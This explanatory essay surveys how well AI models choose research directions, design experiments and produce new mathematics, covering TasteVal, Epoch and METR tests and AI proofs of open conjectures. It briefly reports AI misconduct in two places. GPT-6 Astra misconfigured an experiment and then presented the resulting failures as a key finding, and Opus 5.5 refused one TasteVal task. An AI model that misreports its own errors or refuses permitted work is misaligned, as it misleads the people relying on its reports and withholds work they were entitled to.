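The models were less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it was any better than taking the experiment the model had written first. The models could still have judgment, because a model may tend to write its best idea first, in which case the order already reflects that judgment and ranking adds little.

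The models' forecasts of whether their own experiments would pass were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often experiments passed. But they weren't measurably better than forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that had only the paper and the registered plans, so coming up with an experiment apparently didn't help a model predict whether it would work.

The main weakness of this evidence is that models did the auditing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which model-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. The audits are therefore more credible on which experiments were sound than on which were new or surprising.

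Models have trouble choosing between directions in engineering as well as in research. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on both, with two kinds of question for each field. The models averaged about 51% on each kind of research question, but 58% on one kind of engineering question and 36% on the other, so how a choice arises seems to matter more than the field it belongs to.

### Designing experiments for a problem someone else chose

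The most favourable evidence about models' taste comes from TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026. It tests how well a model designs a series of experiments and learns from the results, but not whether the model can find a problem worth solving, because every task supplies the problem.

The eight tasks all come from AI research and include choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in general terms, and a coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. The researcher reads the report and proposes the next experiment. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't win by being a better programmer.

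Each attempt can use up to 120 hours in total and up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and time limits. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard for comparison.

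Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing it saves:

compute multiplier = (computing the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing the model needs to reach the same score)

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the worse of their two final scores. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their best result and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. A model's published figure is an average over its tasks and over six attempts at each.

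Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its typical attempt beat the best of several expert attempts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly because the experts' time was expensive. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

A model can have a multiplier of 2.3 without its final results being 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and takes another 20 hours to reach the rest. A model that scores about 5% higher at every point would reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. This may help explain why the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every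 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the winning ideas were new. They had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned** submissions followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings.
- **Composed** submissions combined published methods in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified** submissions changed the structure of at least one borrowed method.
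- **Invented** submissions contained at least one structural part that didn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful attempts. The experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the lack of invention isn't strong evidence that models lack originality. These tasks evidently reward the kind of creativity that Boden called combining familiar ideas, so they can't show whether models fall short of people at the deeper kinds.

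The tasks also come with an exact measure of success, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. Real research seldom offers this. To test how much these conditions mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and gave no intermediate scores. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5.

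With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts could still see their scores. Without them, the experts might have slowed down just as much. In almost every attempt, the models responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, but those results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

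### Recognising which results matter

Training the same model twice from different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If two such runs score 70.1 and 70.9, a new method that scores 71.0 may not be an improvement. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different starting value.

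Fable 5.1 nonetheless did about as well as the best experts overall, with a multiplier of 1.68 and a wide confidence interval that includes 1. When scores are frequent and reliable, a researcher who chases a false improvement soon gets another chance to find a real one. Chasing false improvements would do more damage in a project that ends with a single expensive experiment.

A good researcher can also save time by predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn showed models the records of unfinished TasteVal attempts and asked them to predict the score of a later experiment, using 1,173 experiments in total. The simplest method is to predict that the next score will equal the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because scores vary randomly. The best models' error is now about halfway between the simple method's error and that minimum. Error has fallen slowly since GPT-4 Turbo,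 and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap around October 2030.

In other tests, models have misread what they observed. Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

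A person who made this mistake would have written working code, run the experiment and reported the numbers accurately, but failed to ask why so many answers were missing. Automatic tests of the code would probably not have caught the mistake. In June, METR (2026) reported a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model could solve some software tasks that none of the public models evaluated by METR had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

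### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score, so their rapid doubling doesn't show whether models' judgment is improving at the same rate. When METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, it limited the claim to verifiable tasks. In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment.

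In one of them, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, as METR's own researchers do in their work. To do this well, the model has to decide which ability is worth measuring, invent a way to measure it and foresee how the test could mislead. METR's staff then score the design. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

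These seemingly conflicting verdicts are compatible if meeting the bar requires only a competent design and being useful requires more, such as measuring something METR doesn't already measure. On that reading, models have improved considerably within a year but still haven't produced anything METR would want to use. The summary gives no figure for people, so it's unclear how often a skilled outsider's design would satisfy METR's staff.

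In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Such arguments have no answer key, so models usually have to be judged against human ratings. A model can do badly by that standard because it overlooks a flaw in an argument, which is plainly a failure of judgment, or because it weighs considerations differently from the raters, which may not be.

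METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch grades models' work by hand, using the standard it applies to employees, and would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgment or picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart.

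In Hong's November test, every model fell short of the employee standard on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

That last weakness matters a great deal for automation. A company can make up for a model's uneven output by having it produce ten versions and choose the best, but only if the model, or somebody else, can recognise the best one.

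Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail most of those that remain. The average score and the reasons for failure are therefore better guides to progress than the number of tasks passed.

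### Why the results don't contradict each other

TasteVal and Epoch's test give seemingly conflicting results because they require different things of a model. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the best experts, whereas Hong and colleagues report for Epoch that leading models suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into feasible experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn have already chosen the problem and the measure of success in TasteVal, and the coding agent fills in the details. A model that plans a project for Epoch has to decide much more of this itself.

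Scores along the way probably matter even more. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. At Epoch, models tended to stop at their first attempt. A score can show that a model's work isn't good enough yet, so the model can try something else. Without scores, the model has to find the flaws itself, which is hard for models that rate their own work above better human work.

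The standards also differ, since TasteVal compares models with people, while METR and Epoch judge whether a model's work is good enough to use. A model could design evaluations better than most people and still never satisfy METR, if most people's designs would also fail. Epoch's result is different under a lower standard, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to.

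A model can write many good proposals and still have mediocre taste, because quantity can make up for poor selection when ideas take little effort to test. In Kanke's study, 73 of the 415 experiments were valuable and not obvious. Someone who picked among them at random would have to run between five and six, on average, to find one. If an agent can run each experiment overnight, that takes a few nights of computing. If each took a researcher 103 hours, as in the Stanford study, one success would take about 585 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. A model that could double the share of good picks would halve that time.

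## New results in mathematics and computer science

In early 2025, people who doubted that language models could be creative argued that the models had read more than any person could, yet had made no notable discovery. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems with so much in memory hadn't noticed connections that people had missed. The researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science.

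In response, Abram Demski's *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* asked readers for examples. He had heard second-hand about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained the likely problem and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist couldn't find the idea online. Readers offered other cases, but these were also uncertain. One model's idea had impressed an immunologist, though nobody in the discussion knew whether it worked. Another system had matched a biology team's unpublished result, but the team had apparently given it a related paper of their own.

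Wyeth set no strict criterion, but said a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for that purpose. He would also have been convinced if mathematicians who worked with models began to outcompete those who worked alone.

### Searching for programs

One reader thought that FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, already qualified. It works in a loop:

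1. A language model writes a program that builds a candidate solution to a problem.
2. A checker runs the program and scores the result.
3. The system keeps the programs that scored best, shows some of them to the model and asks for a new variation.

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points with eight digits each, which it found after generating millions of programs. The points in a cap set are lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points have digits that add up to a multiple of 3 in every place. With two digits, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but adding 22 spoils it because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both places. A computer can check the 512-point set almost instantly, because there are only 130,816 pairs of points and each pair rules out only one other point.

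Another participant objected that the model had only generated programs inside a larger system, which produced no further theorems once its engineers moved on. This objection applies less to AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that used the same approach on many problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36.

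Program search needs a score that rises as the work improves. For cap sets, that score is the size of the set, so the system can measure its progress. A half-finished proof has no such score, because a promising start and a dead end can look the same. In the most important results of 2026, models wrote entire proofs rather than using program search.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that a certain kind of puzzle is hard even for someone willing to accept a very poor solution. The puzzle consists of equations of the form

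xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where "mod p" means that numbers wrap around at p, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The puzzle is easy if all the equations are compatible. Suppose that p is 5 and the equations are x₁ − x₂ = 2, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 3. Setting x₃ to 0 makes x₂ equal 1 and x₁ equal 3, and everything fits. If the last equation ends in 4 instead, no choice of values satisfies more than two of the three. A solver who works from one unknown to the next will run into a contradiction without learning which equation to give up.

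The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states the conjecture in a talk abstract that Aaronson reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). It says that if p is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy 1% of the equations, even when some choice of values satisfies 99%. Random guessing satisfies one equation in p on average, so the claim would fail if p were 100 or less. NP-hard means that a fast method for this puzzle would yield fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can beat the standard approximations even slightly.

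Human mathematicians were also making progress on the Unique Games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later, he and two students posted a 95-page paper on a weaker version, in which up to four values of one unknown can fit a single value of the other. The paper came out of seven years of research, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI released its proof of the full conjecture on 6 October, in its batch of 372 results.

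The proof's main new idea is a code. Proofs of this kind turn a problem that is already known to be hard into a set of equations. Along the way, they write parts of a solution in a very redundant form, so that a checker who reads only two entries has a good chance of catching an error. Researchers had two standard codes for this:

- The Hadamard code records whether the sum of each possible selection of the message's bits is odd or even. A 10-bit message takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries.
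- The long code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. A 10-bit message takes 2¹⁰²⁴ entries.

A noise test checks whether the answers to two slightly different questions agree. A correct long code nearly always passes, because a slight change to a question rarely changes the answer for a given message, but the code is enormous. A correct Hadamard code is shorter but often fails, because leaving one bit out of a sum can turn it from odd to even. Moshkovitz's new construction, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", has a tree structure, and she says it avoids the limitations of both older codes.

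She was less polite in messages from the night of the release, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes. She described "a completely new bizarre code" and complained that nobody could read the paper without AI help. She had been working on the conjecture since about 2009, so her description of the code as "completely new" is strong evidence that it wasn't in the literature.

People supplied the conjecture, the older codes and the general form of the argument, and OpenAI's unreleased model produced the proof. The model also produced a version in Lean, a language in which a small program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Moshkovitz then studied the written version with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and GPT-6 Astra, and gave a three-hour lecture on it in November.

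The Lean version was important because the rest of the batch varied in quality. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over sign errors and corrected 14 more. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof might have problems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result overturned an assumption that many computer scientists had made. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition joins three variables or their opposites with "or", such as "x or y or not z". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Researchers had found methods faster than trying them all, but the time these took still grew exponentially.

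In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time. Researchers used this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, the algorithm takes time

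2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to a half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the paper's settings and found that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm has no practical use, but the hypothesis was about what happens as n grows without limit.

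Anthropic published its own refutation at about the same time. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million output tokens (roughly as much text as a hundred novels). A person presumably chose the problem, and Anthropic's researchers later worked with Claude on the presentation.

Besides papers on 3-SAT, the 92 works in Anthropic's bibliography include work on tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers) and the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system). This suggests that the model brought in tools from algebra, though a bibliography is weak evidence about how a proof works.

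Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended result. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the result with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary one of 18 pages. According to Mazor and Pass's account, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and candidate constructions. Knowing that the hypothesis was false must have helped them, since for the previous 27 years anyone looking for such an algorithm had good reason to think that it didn't exist.

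### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes thin out among larger numbers at a rate that mathematicians can estimate closely. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a condition that limits how wrong the estimate can be. He considered the zeta function, which encodes the positions of the primes, and conjectured that all its zeros apart from a simple, well-understood set lie on a single line. If so, then for every x from 2,657 upwards, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is less than

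√x × ln x / (8π)

For x = 1,000,000, the formula allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. Computers can confirm individual cases like this one, but showing that the formula holds for every x requires a proof.

AI systems approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt that still improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already worked through that proof.

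Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had found the October refutation alone, but this proof was a collaboration, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have chosen the right setting by itself.

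Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than a paper. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisations had confirmed both the formal statement and its proof. Five days after the announcement, the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers, according to *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026).

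### Which kinds of creativity the results show

Boden divides creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring within a set of rules, and changing the rules. The program searches are clearly exploration, because a person chooses the problem and how to score solutions, and the system looks for programs that score higher.

The recent records for elliptic curves are exploration too. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two of these points usually meets the curve at another one, so a few points can generate many more. The curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate infinitely many others in this way. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at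 least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches surpassed what people had found, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May is a better example of combination, because the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The Riemann proof also seems to be an example, since Alpöge was looking for a place where two ideas would work together. A full explanation might reveal something stranger, though.

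The new code in the Unique Games proof is the hardest result to classify. It fits into a kind of argument that researchers have used for decades, so in that sense the model was exploring. But if the rule was that such arguments use the long code, the Hadamard code or a close relative, the model broke it. None of the results introduced a new kind of mathematical object as important as non-Euclidean geometry. Very few human results have done so either, so the lack of one in a year of AI mathematics is weak evidence about what models can do.

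### Closed spaces and mathematicians' standards

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, including ones that people couldn't make, in a closed space where the rules are fixed. Mathematics is closed because a program can check whether a proof is valid. The results therefore don't contradict him, and they are weak evidence about research in which scientists must first decide what counts as data.

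The closed-space view doesn't show that the proofs are unoriginal, because human mathematicians work under the same rules of logic and nobody concludes that their proofs are unoriginal. A model also couldn't have found these proofs by trying every possibility. Long proofs, like long plans, have far too many possible forms, so the model must have had some way of choosing promising ones.

Mathematicians have also judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the unit-distance disproof would have merited a top journal even if people alone had produced it. Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. OpenAI had asked for his commentary, but specialists have reacted similarly unprompted. After OpenAI's August results, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI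 and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he cared deeply about several of the problems and had spent a couple of years on one of them as a graduate student.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* called the unit-distance result impressive but not a radical break from earlier progress. The result can still be original, since a discovery can be new even when the trend made something like it likely. At the start of 2026, Jack Clark wrote that AI had not yet shown creativity in a major way. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) says that models have since made a tremendous advance in "creative-seeming math breakthroughs". Clark has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, but the theorems support his claim.

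Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and the models have done less well at explaining this. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult manuscript as a student until he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none. Anyone relying on 17 million lines of Lean similarly has a checked proof without the intuition behind it. It is fair to criticize the models' write-ups for this, though Fortnow points out that people's early drafts are often unclear too. An unclear write-up doesn't make the ideas less original, as Moshkovitz found when she worked out what the strange code was doing.

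Models have now produced novel insights by Wyeth's own test, since the conjectures were open, people cared about them, and nobody had invented them for a model to solve. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is particularly hard to explain as recall, because the training data would have included many papers that assumed the hypothesis was true. Wyeth may still have been right about the models of early 2025, and a model may still fail on the next problem it is given. OpenAI's model got no result on most of the problems it attempted in October.

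### Solving a problem and posing one

People had posed all of these problems, and posing a good problem can be a major contribution. Khot noticed that one statement about simple equations would settle the difficulty of many optimisation problems, which gave researchers a reason to study it for 24 years. Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis was false, but researchers used it to show how the difficulty of one problem depends on that of another, and those connections remain valid.

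In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials because, if true, it would rule out a certain kind of advantage for quantum computers. Aaronson writes that some of the people who later worked on it barely cared about the quantum application and just wanted to solve the problem. In early November a start-up announced a proof supplied by an internal Claude model, though Aaronson and Ambainis had been the ones to see why a proof would matter.

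The two activities overlap somewhat, because a long proof requires its author to pose many smaller questions. A model that invents a code, for example, has to choose which properties the code should have. But it can test that choice by checking whether the proof works, whereas someone who proposes a new conjecture may wait years to learn whether it leads to further results.

Models can already write conjectures. In the 2025 discussion, one reader described a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez for which models had suggested an interesting conjecture and a more elegant proof of it. By April 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting cases in which algorithms had formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help. Other mathematicians have had very little time to build on these conjectures, so it is too early to tell whether any will organise a field as Khot's did.

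## Whether predicting the next word rules out planning and new ideas

A common argument holds that language models can't originate anything because of how developers train them. It has two premises:

- Developers train a language model to match existing text.
- Anything that matches existing text contains nothing new.

If both premises were true, the proofs of 2026 would have been impossible, so at least one is false. Finding out which one is still worthwhile, because a weaker version of the argument might explain why models rarely produce new ideas.

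### The imitation argument

The second premise is wrong because a model can match the patterns in its training text without copying the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, including texts nobody has written. Suppose its training text contains 300 adjectives and 300 nouns, but only 5,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs. A model that has learned how adjectives and nouns go together will also give some probability to the other 85,000. Most of these pairs are dull or meaningless, but a few might make a good metaphor. A new pair can be creative even though its words are old. Boden counts combining familiar ideas as one of the main kinds of creativity, and a definition that excluded it would exclude much of people's creative work.

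The computer scientist François Fleuret replies more directly that people who had new ideas wrote the training text. When an author introduces a new idea, a model can predict the words well only if it gave the idea a reasonable probability before reading it. Training therefore rewards anything that helps a model anticipate new ideas, such as a grasp of the problem the author was trying to solve.

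Fleuret's reply describes what a perfect predictor would do, and real training may not produce one. Even a perfect predictor would normally be only as inventive as the people it imitates. If one in 10,000 pages of its training text contains an original idea, about one in 10,000 of the pages it writes would too. Published papers also leave out most of the failed attempts, so a model trained on them learns more about finished ideas than about how to find them.

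The first premise is true only of the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes successful attempts more likely whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. A model trained this way could learn a method that appears nowhere in its training text, although researchers disagree about how often this happens.

A different problem, which Mossel raises in *The Refutability Gap*, is that nobody can refute a claim of novelty without searching the model's training data. This matters much less for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because specialists would have noticed an earlier published refutation.

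### A shortcut on a star-shaped map

Bachmann and Nagarajan make a more careful argument against next-token prediction. LeCun's argument about compounding errors assumes that a model has learned to predict each step fairly well and then makes mistakes while generating text. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether the failure can happen earlier, during training, so that the model never learns to predict an important step.

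They tested this with the star-shaped map described earlier, on which small models did no better than chance. Here is a small example with three paths:

- 10 → 4 → 27 → 61
- 10 → 35 → 8 → 52
- 10 → 19 → 73 → 40

The prompt lists the nine links in random order, then gives the start (10) and the goal (52). The right answer is 10, 35, 8, 52. Working backwards makes it easy to find. Only 8 leads to 52, only 35 leads to 8, and 10 leads to 35, so the first step must be 35.

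Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct earlier words at every position, even where it would have predicted different ones. When the model has to predict 8, it already has 10 and 35, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 35. It can find 52 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only for the first step, because three links start at 10.

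Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about planning from the later steps. It has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone, and a search that traces two links correctly but gets the third wrong earns no more credit than one that is wrong throughout. If the search has five stages and the model could use any of ten operations at each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible procedures. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with path length.

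The researchers checked this explanation by giving trained models a random first step. The models nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

The researchers also tried removing the shortcut through what they call teacherless training. It replaces the correct earlier words with blank placeholders, so the model must predict the entire path from the map. Most models couldn't fit the training examples. On some of the easier maps, though, models learned to solve new examples, and they learned the steps nearest the goal first.

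Later work found the same failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that models perform at chance even with two paths of five points each, and that teacherless training works inconsistently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that the first step is hard to learn even on its own. Researchers have shown that this kind of model can represent a solution, but according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it was still unknown whether ordinary training could find one.

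Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no outside program could recover a plan from a model that had failed in this way seems too strong for the star map. If a checker rejected wrong answers, a model guessing among five paths would find the right one after five attempts on average. But if a task had ten such choices in a row and the checker could judge only the final result, the model would need nearly 10 million attempts on average.

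The result also applies only to models that must answer immediately. A reasoning model can write "52, 8, 35, 10" in its working and then reverse the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree that training on this kind of working would avoid the problem. Reinforcement learning might also help, but probably only if the model writes some working. Without it, a reward for the correct path shows only whether the first step was right, and the model already got that information from ordinary training. With working, the reward can reinforce attempts that happened to search backwards.

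Bachmann and Nagarajan are less hopeful about fiction. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author probably had to invent the backstory first. A model in training already has the conflict and the backstory when it predicts the resolution, so it could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan them. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary conflicts and then force an ending onto them. They haven't tested this, and a model that writes an outline before the story might avoid this problem.

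### Planning the punchline first

Nagarajan and colleagues extended the argument from planning to creativity. They designed four small tasks that, like the joke about spies and sneakers, require a hidden choice before the first word:

| Task | What the model must produce | What it is meant to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two items, then the "parent" they are both linked to | A joke that ends in a punchline |
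| Triangle discovery | Three items that are all linked to each other | More complex wordplay |
| Circle construction | A scrambled list of links that form a circle | A puzzle or plot that can be resolved |
| Line construction | A scrambled list of links that form a line | A simpler version of the same thing |

In the discovery tasks, the model has to learn a network of links from its training examples and recall it later. The construction tasks need no stored facts. For instance, the links 3→7, 9→3 and 7→9 form a circle because they lead from 3 to 7 to 9 and back to 3.

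Nagarajan and colleagues score creativity as the share of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from its other outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are valid. If 300 of those are copies of training examples and another 150 are repeats, the score is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.

The sibling task shows why next-token training might lower this score. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the model would need to learn 5,000 parent-child links. But the parent comes last in the output, so a model in training can take a shortcut by working out the parent from the two children it has already received. It then has to learn which second child can follow each first child, a total of 245,000 ordered pairs. The model can still learn the task, but it needs many more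 examples.

In the experiments, teacherless training raised the creativity score of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, nearly fivefold on the discovery tasks. It brought little or no improvement in smaller models that write from left to right. The experiments also included diffusion models, which start with a blank sequence and fill it in over several rounds. These scored up to five times as high as left-to-right models of similar size. The left-to-right models lost most of their points by copying training examples.

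The benefit was also much smaller on a more realistic task, summarising news articles. Teacherless training led larger models to write slightly more varied summaries of the same quality, but on one of the two datasets the difference wasn't always noticeable.

Later work on the same tasks suggests that no single change to how a model generates text will help with all of them. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) steered models towards or away from the output of a simpler component that predicts several tokens ahead. Steering towards that output raised creativity on the discovery tasks, while steering away from it raised creativity on the construction tasks.

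### Random seeds

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness to the input instead of to the choice of tokens. They put a string of random characters, called a seed, before each training example, then gave the model new seeds when testing it. The seeds were unrelated to the examples.

Even when the model always chose its most likely token, new seeds produced varied and original outputs. Longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored almost zero for creativity, even when it sampled tokens randomly.

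The researchers say they don't understand why this works. One of their guesses is that a seed lets the model settle on one idea at the start, whereas a model without a seed has to consider several possible ideas at once and work out the probability of each token across all of them. Settling on an idea early would be especially useful for a joke, where the setup and the punchline have to fit together.

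The method requires special training, and Nagarajan and colleagues don't know whether it would help outside their small tasks. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) tries a training-free version on large models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt includes a random string and an instruction to use it to guide any arbitrary choice. This differs from training a model to use a seed because it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions.

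### What small tasks can show about large models

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failure on a minimal task is more informative than success, because a model that fails the simple version will also fail harder ones. This claim seems too strong. Their models had far fewer weights than leading models, learned from a limited number of examples and had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. A large model that fails when trained and tested this way might still succeed under normal conditions.

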